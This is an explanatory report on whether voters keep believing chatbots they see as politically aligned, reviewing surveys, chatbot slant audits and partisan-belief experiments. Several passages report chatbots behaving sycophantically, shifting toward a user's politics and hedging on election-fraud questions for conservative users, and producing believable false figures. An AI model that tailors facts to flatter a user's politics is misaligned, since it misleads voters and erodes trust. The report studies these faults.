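# Whether people keep believing an unreliable AI that they see as being on their side

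## The question and the ideas it rests on

People usually give more weight to a claim when it comes from their own political group than when the same claim comes from the opposing one. Psychologists and political scientists have documented this for claims from politicians, newspapers and neighbours. People now get claims from AI chatbots too, and many users believe that some chatbots lean left or right. Do people listen more to a chatbot they see as being on their side, and would they keep listening after it had given them wrong answers?

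Suppose a voter thinks a chatbot favours her party. She asks it how much violent crime rose in her state last year, and it answers 12 percent, which suits her party's campaign. A colleague then shows her state statistics showing a rise of 2 percent, and she accepts that the chatbot was wrong. The next day she asks it about the state budget. Does she believe this answer as much as she would have before the mistake? And would she have lost more trust if she thought the chatbot favoured the other party? Most people probably lose some trust in any source that misleads them, so the second question is the one that needs evidence.

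Some voters already use chatbots in roughly this way. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours on his porch going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. He also called it a "people pleaser". He was complaining about flattery, not false figures, but he consulted the chatbot despite knowing of a weakness that bears directly on political advice.

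### What a chatbot is and why it makes errors

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a question, it predicts a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the answer is complete. Before release, the developers train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text.

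This procedure is designed to produce likely text. When a fact appears often and consistently in the training text, the likely answer is also the true one. When the fact is obscure, or newer than the training text, the model can still produce a figure of the right form and a believable size, and nothing in the procedure checks it against a record. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Because people tend to rate agreement highly, training on their ratings also pushes the model towards whatever the user already thinks, a separate fault that researchers call sycophancy.

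Developers have worked hard to reduce false answers. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) list several remedies, including retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and bases its answers on them. Retrieval helps a great deal, though a system can still fetch a poor page or misread a good one. Errors have become rarer, but they still occur. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

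A wrong answer also looks just like a right one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* contrasts search engines, which return a list of different sources, with chatbots, which return a single fluent answer. Someone reading a list can see that one page belongs to a statistics office and another to a campaign, but a chatbot's user has less to go on unless they open the links, and many do not. In the 27 countries and territories where the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and fewer than half of those users (4% of people) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. The rest judge the answer largely by what they think of the chatbot.

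### How many people ask chatbots about politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a February survey of 5,119 people for the Pew Research Center, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. The share who ask about politics is much smaller, and the figure varies with the wording of the question.

The most narrowly worded question gives the lowest figure. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October 2026. According to the Fingerlakes1.com news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of this group wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide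 whom to vote for. The group numbered 427, so each of these percentages could be off by nearly six points. The 71% are notable because they were using the chatbot to judge their other sources.

More people report using chatbots when surveys use broader questions. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, found that about two in ten of 2,954 Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the previous week, though only a third of those users said they had used it to look for information about politics. Stated intentions are a poor guide to actual use. caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% of registered voters polled in May 2026 expected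 to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That is nearly double the share of adults Pew found doing anything similar in October, although the two polls sampled different populations.

In one British survey, the share of people who reported using chatbots for political information depended on how the question was worded. Luettgau and colleagues asked 2,499 eligible voters about their chatbot use just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had researched politics or current affairs with them, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. But only 9% of the sample named chatbots when asked for their sources of political information.

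The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year. Use was higher at the political extremes, at 16% of people who called themselves very left-wing and 15% of those who called themselves very right-wing. The institute attributes this to their greater interest in news. The people with the strongest sense of having a side are therefore also among the most likely to use chatbots for news.

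### Judging a claim by who makes it

Few voters can check a crime figure themselves, so they judge it by who is speaking. Research on source credibility, which took its modern form in the work of the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale in the early 1950s, distinguishes whether people think a source knows the truth from whether they think it would tell it. Sharing a political side with the source can raise both judgements. Judging a claim by its source is often reasonable. Shin cites the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins for the view that trusted sources are shortcuts that let people who know little still judge sensibly.

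The *perceived side* of a source is the political or social group that a user believes it belongs to or favours, whether or not the belief is right. The voter's chatbot has a perceived side because she thinks it favours one, even if it is in fact even-handed. (This report doesn't use the word "alignment" for this because in AI research it refers to whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend.) An *in-group source* is one that a user sees as belonging to their own group, and an *out-group source* is one that they see as belonging to the opposing group. *Perceived neutrality* is the belief that a source favours no side, whether or not the source is actually balanced or accurate. Of the British respondents who had used chatbots for political information, 62% saw them as neutral and 38% as partisan.

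Users judge which side a chatbot is on partly from *source cues*, information about who is speaking, such as a party label or a brand name. *Message congruence* is how well a claim suits the user's politics, regardless of who makes it. The crime figure came from a chatbot that the voter liked, and it was also the number that her party wanted, so her belief in it doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced her. A chatbot that keeps giving welcome answers will also come to seem like a friend. To separate the effects of source and message, a researcher has to attach the same claim to different sources, or have one source make claims that suit different parties.

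When people believe an in-group source more than an out-group one, they may be favouring the first, discounting the second, or both. The *in-group bonus* is the extra influence a source gains from seeming to share the user's side, and the *out-group penalty* is the influence it loses from seeming to oppose it. Researchers can measure either effect only by comparison with a neutral source. *Affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one, could contribute to both.

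### Why trust and persuasion can part

Studies distinguish between trust, reliance and persuasion, which are treated as the same thing in everyday speech. *Trust* is the user's estimate of how much to believe a source. *Reliance* is acting on the source's advice, for example by changing an answer to match it. *Persuasion* is the change in a person's stated belief or answer that a message or conversation causes.

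A person can distrust a source and still change her mind because of it. A juror who knows that the defence lawyer's job is to win may still find the lawyer's argument convincing, because she can weigh the reasons without taking the lawyer's word for anything. Chatbots are well suited to persuading people this way, since they supply reasons and facts on request and at any length, and experiments show that conversations with them change political opinions. A distrusted source can also change someone's mind if she remembers a claim but forgets where it came from.

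Surveys give some evidence that people use chatbots they don't trust, though less than the headline numbers suggest. Only 12% of Shin's respondents trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time, and over half almost never did. Two in ten had used chatbots for such information, so even if everyone who trusted them was also a user, about four in ten users did not generally trust the source. Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

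But much of the distrust comes from people who do not use chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users, and in the British survey 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information called them accurate. A partisan may also call an answer inaccurate because it was unwelcome, even without finding an error. These surveys show that some people keep using a source they doubt, but they do not measure persuasion. That would take an experiment that records what people believe before and after using a chatbot.

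So to tell whether the voter with the crime figure still believes the chatbot, we need to measure both how she rates it and whether she accepts what it tells her next. She might rate it lower the next day but still accept its account of the budget just as readily.

### A head start or forgiveness

The idea that people keep believing a chatbot on their side contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that an in-group chatbot has a *starting advantage*, meaning that users trust it more before they have seen how accurate it is. The other is that it has *protection from error*, meaning that users lose less trust in it after a mistake than they would in another source that made the same mistake.

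In an invented example with trust measured from 0 to 100, an in-group chatbot starts at 70 and a neutral one at 60. Each then makes the same mistake, and its users find out. Protection from error is how much more trust the neutral chatbot loses than the in-group one.

| What users do | In-group chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Protection from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat its side as a guess about accuracy, then drop the guess | 70 → 50 | 60 → 50 | −10 |
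| Mark every source down alike | 70 → 60 | 60 → 50 | 0 |
| Forgive their own side | 70 → 67 | 60 → 50 | +7 |

The starting advantage is 10 points in every row. Where users mark all sources down alike, the in-group chatbot is still ahead after the mistake, and a researcher who measured trust only at that point might take this for forgiveness. It is only the head start. One more mistake brings the chatbot down to 50, where the neutral one already stood, so its perceived side has bought it a single extra error. Where users forgive, five such mistakes leave the in-group chatbot at 55 while the neutral one has sunk to 10. Only protection from error would let a chatbot stay persuasive, because of its side, among people who know that it is unreliable. (It might stay persuasive for other reasons, such as good arguments, but those would serve a neutral chatbot equally well.)

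The top row is the rival expectation, which is quite plausible. On this view, people have no special loyalty to a chatbot that shares their politics. They use its side to guess whether it will be right until they have seen its record, and then they go by that. The voter would therefore lose more trust in a chatbot on her side than in a neutral one after the same mistake, because she had expected more of it. Formal models of learning support this view, provided that the user sees enough answers marked right or wrong.

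That proviso is hard to meet in politics. *Outcome feedback* means being told, after receiving advice, whether it was correct. Some election questions supply it almost automatically. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives examples of what Americans now ask AI platforms, such as where their polling place is, and people sent to the wrong place will find out when they arrive. Claims about crime or the budget don't come with that kind of feedback. The voter learned of her error only because a colleague happened to know the figures and she believed the colleague. Had she dismissed the correction as the other party's spin, she would have kept trusting the chatbot because she would not have thought it was wrong.

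## How a chatbot comes to be seen as taking a side

A chatbot can gain or lose from its side only if the user thinks it has one. Chatbots don't have party labels as politicians do, so users have to rely on clues. These include the slant of the chatbot's answers, the outlets it cites, who owns it, what politicians say about it, how often it agrees with the user, and any persona, meaning a character that its makers or users have told it to play. These clues often conflict.

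### The slant of its answers

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 language models with Americans whose politics are on record. Each model voted on 1,221 bills as if it were a member of Congress, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if it were a justice, and answered 46 policy questions from a national survey of 60,000 voters. The researchers placed models and people on common scales based on how similarly they answered.

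Where the models fall politically depends on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, they are spread out between the two parties. Compared with Supreme Court justices, every model is to the left of moderate conservatives such as John Roberts. Compared with ordinary voters, every model is on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones are well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

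A model with a moderate average can also take strong positions on single topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing. Someone who asked it mainly about policing would see it as conservative. Across all models and topics, though, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

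Few people ask a chatbot to vote on a bill, so Aldahoul and colleagues also collected 1,019 political questions that real users had put to older versions of ChatGPT. They sent the questions to five other models and used three AI judges to rate the slant of every answer. The judges rated 81% of ChatGPT's original answers neutral, and between 64% and 80% of the other models' answers. These percentages are rough because the judges' ratings often differed. Still, most answers in ordinary use probably have no obvious slant, and a user might need to read quite a few to notice a pattern.

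Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test of seven chatbots with two quizzes that people take to find out their own politics, the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. Five of the chatbots were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok), and two came from conservative social media companies (Arya, from Gab, and Truth Search, from Truth Social). Gemini kept refusing to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did too. The mainstream chatbots that did answer still leaned left, with the partial exception of Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Since the two quizzes gave such different results, Grok's users are unlikely to agree on which side it takes.

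Chatbots give more slanted answers to more pointed questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

The widest split came from a test that forbade hedging. In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models from OpenAI and Musk's company to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 responses and 375 of Grok's, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). Convovo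 used the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Hardly any ordinary users will have seen these answers, but many people learned of them from headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

A user also judges a chatbot's slant relative to her own politics. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that Grok nudges its users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge theirs towards the centre-left. Most people would feel Grok pulling them to the right, but a hardline conservative would feel it pulling to the left and could reasonably conclude that Grok is slightly liberal.

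### The outlets it cites

Convovo let both models search the web, and the pages they found may explain part of the split. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared for 23%. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so the test can't show which one mattered.

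A chatbot's list of sources is a source cue that can mislead users about its politics. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, in reply to every quiz question. But its answers scored as liberal on both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity, a general AI search service. Users who looked at the links would think it was conservative, but they might not if they read only the answers.

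A chatbot can cite partisan outlets without seeming to take a side if the user doesn't recognise them. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had political backing. Only one answer pointed this out. Users who do recognise the outlets sometimes object to them. Conservatives have complained that chatbots rely on left-wing media, and Fox News noted that when it asked ChatGPT about a Democratic Senate candidate's old Reddit posts, the first source was a local newspaper story about Republicans picking through them.

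Probably few people come to see a chatbot as taking a side this way. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that only 9% of more than 366,000 citations in AI search answers pointed to news sources, and most people who get news from chatbots don't regularly click through to the original articles.

### Who owns it

Owners give a clearer signal, especially when they change the product in public. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises. Anyone who followed the episode learned whose views Grok was supposed to reflect, even though its answers on social questions often stayed on the left, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to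 Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

The Axios Harris Poll 100 measures how Americans see companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a gap of 1 point. OpenAI's models nevertheless give mostly left-leaning answers to political questions, so voters who judged ChatGPT by its maker could easily disagree with voters who judged it by its answers about which side it is on.

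To produce these scores, the Harris Poll asks people which of the 100 companies they know, then asks each person to rate two of those on six dimensions of reputation. About 325 people rate each company, so each party's average rests on perhaps 100 to 150 people. A 1-point gap could easily be chance, but a 12-point gap probably isn't. Only people who already know a company rate it, which matters more for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

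Even if the gap is reliable, it measures opinions of the company rather than of its chatbot. A Republican may admire OpenAI as an American success and still think that ChatGPT is "woke". The score doesn't record whether the raters use the chatbot, which party they think it favours or whether they believe its answers. Harris attributes the split to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI, and doesn't mention slanted answers. The gap is still relevant because people who like a company may be more willing to trust its products, but it would take an experiment to show that they are.

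### Accusations and personas

Politicians can lead people who have never used a chatbot to see it as taking a side. Conservatives' complaints of liberal bias gained force when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, including some of America's founders. President Trump later signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Liberals have worried about how close AI companies have grown to Trump's administration. The two complaints imply opposite slants, and voters may accept the one they hear from politicians they listen to.

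It isn't clear how much these attacks affect people's views of chatbots. Republicans' view of OpenAI improved relative to Democrats' in the same years that Republican leaders were attacking chatbots as left-wing. But a company's reputation is a rough measure, and the accusations may do more harm while people are using a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short warning of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

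A persona is the most direct way to give a chatbot a side. The developer can train the model on examples of how the character should answer, or add instructions that the user never sees. Gab's Arya shows that this works only partly. Pew's quiz placed it at the far-right end, as a "faith and flag conservative", and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. Yet its answers changed between repetitions on 42.5% of the 80 questions in the two quizzes, and it leaned left more often than not in the Washington Post's test, so its answers might fairly often surprise someone who chose it for its politics.

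Users can also assign a persona themselves, for example by asking for a summary from a strictly conservative perspective. According to PsyPost, researchers call the resulting slant "prompting bias." Users learn little about the chatbot from this slant because they asked for it.

### Its habit of agreeing with the user

Sycophancy differs from the other clues because it changes with the person asking. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) measured political sycophancy in ChatGPT and Grok. A language model played five characters, from an extreme liberal to an extreme conservative, each in three tones of voice. The characters argued with the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccines without stating their ideology outright, and stopped when they judged that they had persuaded the chatbot or never would.

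The chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters, and sometimes encouraged them to act on their beliefs. ChatGPT also recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the extreme liberal character far more often than to the others.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same identically worded factual questions. One was how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 elections were secure, and the chatbot's answer varied with the character's politics. Another was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020. ChatGPT gave a plain no in more than 85% of its replies to centrists and liberals, but in only 60–70% of those to extreme conservatives. It more often told extreme conservatives about "concerns" before saying that investigators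 had found no evidence. Grok's rate of plain no answers fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for extreme conservatives.

Both chatbots almost always said no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking. Their accounts of the main cause of global warming also changed little from user to user. The chatbots seem to adapt to the user where a question leaves room to hedge, and much less where the scientific consensus is firm.

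These figures are probably too high for ordinary users. The characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, and Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as upper limits. The version of ChatGPT they tested, GPT-4o, was already old by early 2026.

Clear signals of a user's politics can have large effects on a chatbot's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%, partly because there was little room left to rise. The models also seemed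 to treat an unidentified user as liberal. When asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

The effect looks much smaller with real users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Each account received the same election questions with memory on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and with memory off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and just 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate. The participants sent ready-made questions and didn't argue, so the audit would miss any shift that builds up during a long conversation.

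### How it can seem to be on everybody's side

Readers of a newspaper all see the same front page, so they can more or less agree on its politics, but chatbot users see only their own conversations. Suppose the voter and her colleague, who supports the other party, each argue with the same chatbot about immigration, and it ends up agreeing with each of them. Each reasonably concludes from their own conversation that the chatbot shares their party's views. Neither is likely to learn that it also agreed with the other unless they compare conversations. A researcher who averaged the two conversations would call the chatbot neutral, although neither user experienced it that way.

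If this were common, many people could see the same chatbot as an in-group source, and few would see it as an opponent. A partisan newspaper can't be seen this way, because what pleases one party's readers tends to annoy the other's.

But moving towards a user's views doesn't always make a chatbot look like an ally. One Republican in the Princeton audit asked whom to vote for in Ohio's Senate race. With memory off, the answer favoured the Democratic side by 1.5 points, and with memory on it was balanced. To that user the chatbot seemed fair, with no sign that it had moved. A Democrat in Michigan got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, but they show that a chatbot that starts on the left can move towards a conservative and end up only in the middle.

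Users may also recognize a chatbot's agreement as flattery. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, called ChatGPT a "people pleaser". Someone who thinks a chatbot flatters everyone has little reason to see it as a member of their party, but they might still feel that it is on their side personally, and that feeling could make them trust it more.

### How settled these perceptions are

People's impressions of a chatbot's politics seem to be fairly loose. Most British users of political chatbots called them neutral in 2024. American chatbot users interviewed in October 2025 generally trusted chatbots but distrusted the news media. MRC (2026), a conservative media watchdog, cites the interviews as a sign that users don't notice the slant it complains of. People do see a slant when asked to look for one. When researchers had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers, Republicans and Democrats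 both saw most of the answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB). Van Green found that few Americans ask chatbots about elections, so most have had little occasion to look. Many of those who don't ask must be going by brands, owners and hearsay.

Brand reputations can change quickly. In the last decade technology companies had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans, but by 2026 that had reversed. In surveys that accompanied the 2026 ranking, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Harris finished collecting the company ratings on March 3, more than seven months before the headlines about Grok's Republicans and GPT's Democrats, so even the 12-point gap may be out of date.

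## Whether politics outweighs truth in what people believe

Some psychologists argue that politics affects what people judge to be true more than the truth itself does. If they are right, users might keep believing a chatbot they see as being on their side even after it makes many errors. The psychologists' evidence comes from headlines, news brands and politicians, which researchers have studied for far longer than chatbots.

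People debating this question often confuse message congruence (the claim suits the reader) with source cues (the claim comes from the reader's side). The two usually occur together, since Republican politicians mostly say things that Republicans like to hear. With a chatbot, one can easily occur without the other. The voter with the crime figure could ask a chatbot she thinks favours her party and get a number that embarrasses it. Evidence that people believe welcome headlines doesn't show that they would believe unwelcome ones from a source on their side.

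### Headlines that suit the reader

The best-known recent evidence that politics outweighs truth comes from Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*. They recruited 2,180 Americans online between 31 January and 17 February 2020, at the start of a presidential election year, according to Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows “politics can trump truth” to a surprising degree*. They analysed 1,808, after excluding people who failed attention checks or used mobile devices. Most participants saw eight headlines about Donald Trump, then president, mixed with eight on other subjects that helped to hide the study's purpose. Half of the Trump headlines were favourable to him and half were not. Half were real and half were made up by the researchers. Participants rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

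The team looked for patterns in the answers of 632 people, registered their predictions, and then tested those predictions on the other 1,176. The second group rated headlines that suited their view of Trump 1.17 points more believable than headlines that didn't, but rated real headlines only 0.51 points more believable than invented ones. Politics had 2.2 times as much effect on the ratings as truth did. People rated invented headlines that suited their view 0.65 points more believable than real ones that didn't.

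Schwalbe and colleagues give the ratio as 1.4 to 2.2 because they compare the effects of politics and truth in two ways. The higher figure is the ratio of the effects in rating points. For the lower one, they first divide each effect by its standard deviation across people. In the exploratory group, politics moved ratings by 1.10 points (standard deviation 1.13) and truth moved them by 0.49 (standard deviation 0.74). The standardised effects are 0.98 and 0.67, and their ratio is lower, at 1.5, because people differ more in how much politics sways their ratings than in how much truth does.

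The preference for politically welcome falsehoods over unwelcome facts was about the same size among people with a bachelor's degree (0.47 standard deviations) as among people without one (0.46). It was somewhat larger among those who did well on a test of reflective reasoning (0.52) than among those who did badly (0.40).

### Why an earlier review found the opposite

Three years earlier, Pennycook and Rand (2021) had concluded in *The Psychology of Fake News* that politics does not trump truth. They pooled 14 studies in which Americans judged real news posts from social media, with as many true headlines as false ones and as many suiting one party as the other. People typically believed true headlines that went against their politics much more than false headlines that suited them. Stanford University's announcement of Schwalbe and colleagues' results, *New study shows that partisanship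 trumps truth*, puts the review's estimate at more than four to one in favour of truth.

Both findings can be right, because the ratio depends heavily on the headlines. To measure the effect of politics, researchers compare how much Trump's supporters and opponents believe the same headline. To measure the effect of truth, they compare true headlines with false ones, so the result depends on how easy the false ones are to spot. If they replace absurd fakes with believable ones, the effect of truth shrinks, even if the readers are the same.

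Schwalbe and colleagues' data show how much this matters. They wrote some fake headlines that were far-fetched, such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion", and others that were quite believable. The table gives effects for the exploratory group, in points on the five-point scale. In the first and last rows, the effect of politics is the average of the published effects for real headlines and for the kind of fake in that row.

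| Fakes set against the real headlines | Effect of truth | Effect of politics | Politics divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched fakes only | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Both kinds | 0.49 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| Believable fakes only | 0.14 | 1.19 | more than 8 |

The same people in the same sitting gave politics slightly more weight than truth, or more than eight times as much, depending on which fakes one counts. If people rated true headlines 1.2 points above false ones and politics moved ratings by 0.3, truth would count four times as much as politics. Fakes that are even easier to spot, or topics that divide people less, would shift the balance toward truth. Every political headline in the 2020 experiment was about Trump, on whom few Americans were neutral, and this probably made politics count for about as much as it ever does.

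The effect of truth is also uncertain because Schwalbe and colleagues used only 24 political headlines, 12 real and 12 fake. A standard analysis gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.56 points for that effect. When they treated the headlines as a sample of all those they might have used, the interval widened to between 0.28 and 0.74. The interval for politics hardly changed, since each headline was welcome to some readers and unwelcome to others. With a different set of similar headlines, the ratio of the two effects could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 4. Nine of the 12 fake headlines were also about Trump's character, while all the real ones were about his policies and performance, so the measured effect of truth is partly an effect of topic.

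Geoffrey Cohen, the senior researcher on the 2020 experiment, points to three other differences in method. One is that participants in earlier studies could see where a headline came from. This probably explains little, because Pennycook and Rand cite many studies in which showing or hiding the publisher barely changed people's judgements of accuracy. Another is that earlier researchers used existing headlines, while the Stanford team wrote its own. This probably mattered because researchers who write their own fakes decide how believable to make them. Familiarity can't be the reason, because seeing a false headline even once makes people more likely to believe it later. New fakes should therefore have been easier to reject, which would have raised the effect of truth.

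The remaining difference, that earlier participants knew what the study was about, seems more important. People who know they are being tested on spotting fake news will probably try harder to spot it. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* supports this. People given a motive to be accurate judged true headlines better (though not false ones) and showed less partisan bias. Chatbot users usually aren't given such a motive, so the 2020 design may be closer to everyday use in this respect.

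Studies can also find a large effect of politics when they ask people what they would share rather than what they believe. When Schwalbe and colleagues asked people how likely they were to share each headline, politics counted 3.7 times as much as truth. Pennycook and Rand's review describes an experiment in which 1,002 people either rated the accuracy of headlines or said whether they would share them. Those who rated accuracy found true headlines much more accurate than false ones, but those asked about sharing were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones. In a separate experiment, people who rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it shared 51% fewer false headlines than people who didn't. Much of what looks like partisan belief online is therefore people sharing things without thinking about whether they are true.

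Both sides of this dispute also agree that politics makes people reject unwelcome truths more than it makes them believe welcome falsehoods. In the 2020 experiment, politics moved ratings of real headlines by 1.27 points and fake ones by 1.07. Pennycook and Rand found that people were slightly better at telling true from false when the headlines suited their politics, and *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* reports the same pattern in a representative sample of Hungarians.

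The bottom row of the table matters most for a chatbot's user, because a chatbot's errors tend to be believable, like a claim that crime rose 12 percent. Readers have little to go on in judging such claims, so whether they are true barely affects whether people believe them. If the voter also likes the number, she has a reason to accept it and hardly any to doubt it. Her colleague's correction, that the true figure is 2 percent, is the sort of unwelcome truth that people tend to reject.

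### Knowledge or motive

People can believe headlines that suit their politics more readily without loyalty distorting their judgement. Pennycook and Rand point out that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the world, partly because they follow different news. It is reasonable to be more sceptical of claims that conflict with one's existing beliefs.

Suppose the voter thinks there is a 60% chance that crime rose sharply last year, and her colleague thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a report of a sharp rise. They agree that the source would report a sharp rise 80% of the time if one had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the voter should now be 86% sure of the rise and her colleague 50% sure. She believes the report far more than her colleague does, even though both want only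 to be right and both treated the report as evidence that quadruples the odds of a rise.

According to Pennycook and Rand, the apparent effect of politics usually shrinks a great deal or disappears when researchers account for what people already believed. They acknowledge that this doesn't quite settle the matter, because political loyalty may have shaped those earlier beliefs.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided the problem by giving people a side that came with no beliefs attached. They ran two experiments with 1,411 people in total. In the one that the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes, more than 600 Americans took a fake personality test that supposedly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers actually assigned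 them at random, so the teams' knowledge of each country was the same on average. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

The researchers analysed the answers using signal detection theory, which separately measures two things that a simple count of mistakes combines. *Truth sensitivity* is how well a person can tell true claims from false ones. The *acceptance threshold* is how convincing a claim has to seem before the person accepts it. Someone who accepts almost every welcome claim has a low threshold for such claims, even if she finds the true ones more convincing than the false ones. Team membership shifted the threshold, so that people accepted claims more readily when they flattered their own team and less readily when they flattered the other team. Differences in knowledge could not have caused this.

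Real politics works in much the same way. When Schwalbe and colleagues reanalysed their main sample with this method, welcome and unwelcome headlines differed by 0.70 in the threshold for accepting them and by only 0.10 in sensitivity to whether they were true, on the same scale. A low threshold may also predict who believes false things better than poor sensitivity does. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* describes four experiments in which people told true headlines from false ones fairly well, but political bias was the more important predictor of falling for the false ones. If most people are about equally good at spotting fakes, whether someone falls for a particular fake depends mainly on how much they wanted to accept it.

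Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, reject both the idea that people are bad at telling true from false and the idea that partisan bias is unimportant. This seems a better summary than either side's simplified claim.

The team experiment shows that motive is enough to produce partisan bias, but not how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from motive. Most participants probably knew little about Nobel Prizes in Spain and Greece, so they had few facts to limit the influence of their preferences. This could make motive look more important than it is in politics. But they had belonged to their team for only a few minutes, and most people care more about their party than about a quiz result, which could make motive look less important. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

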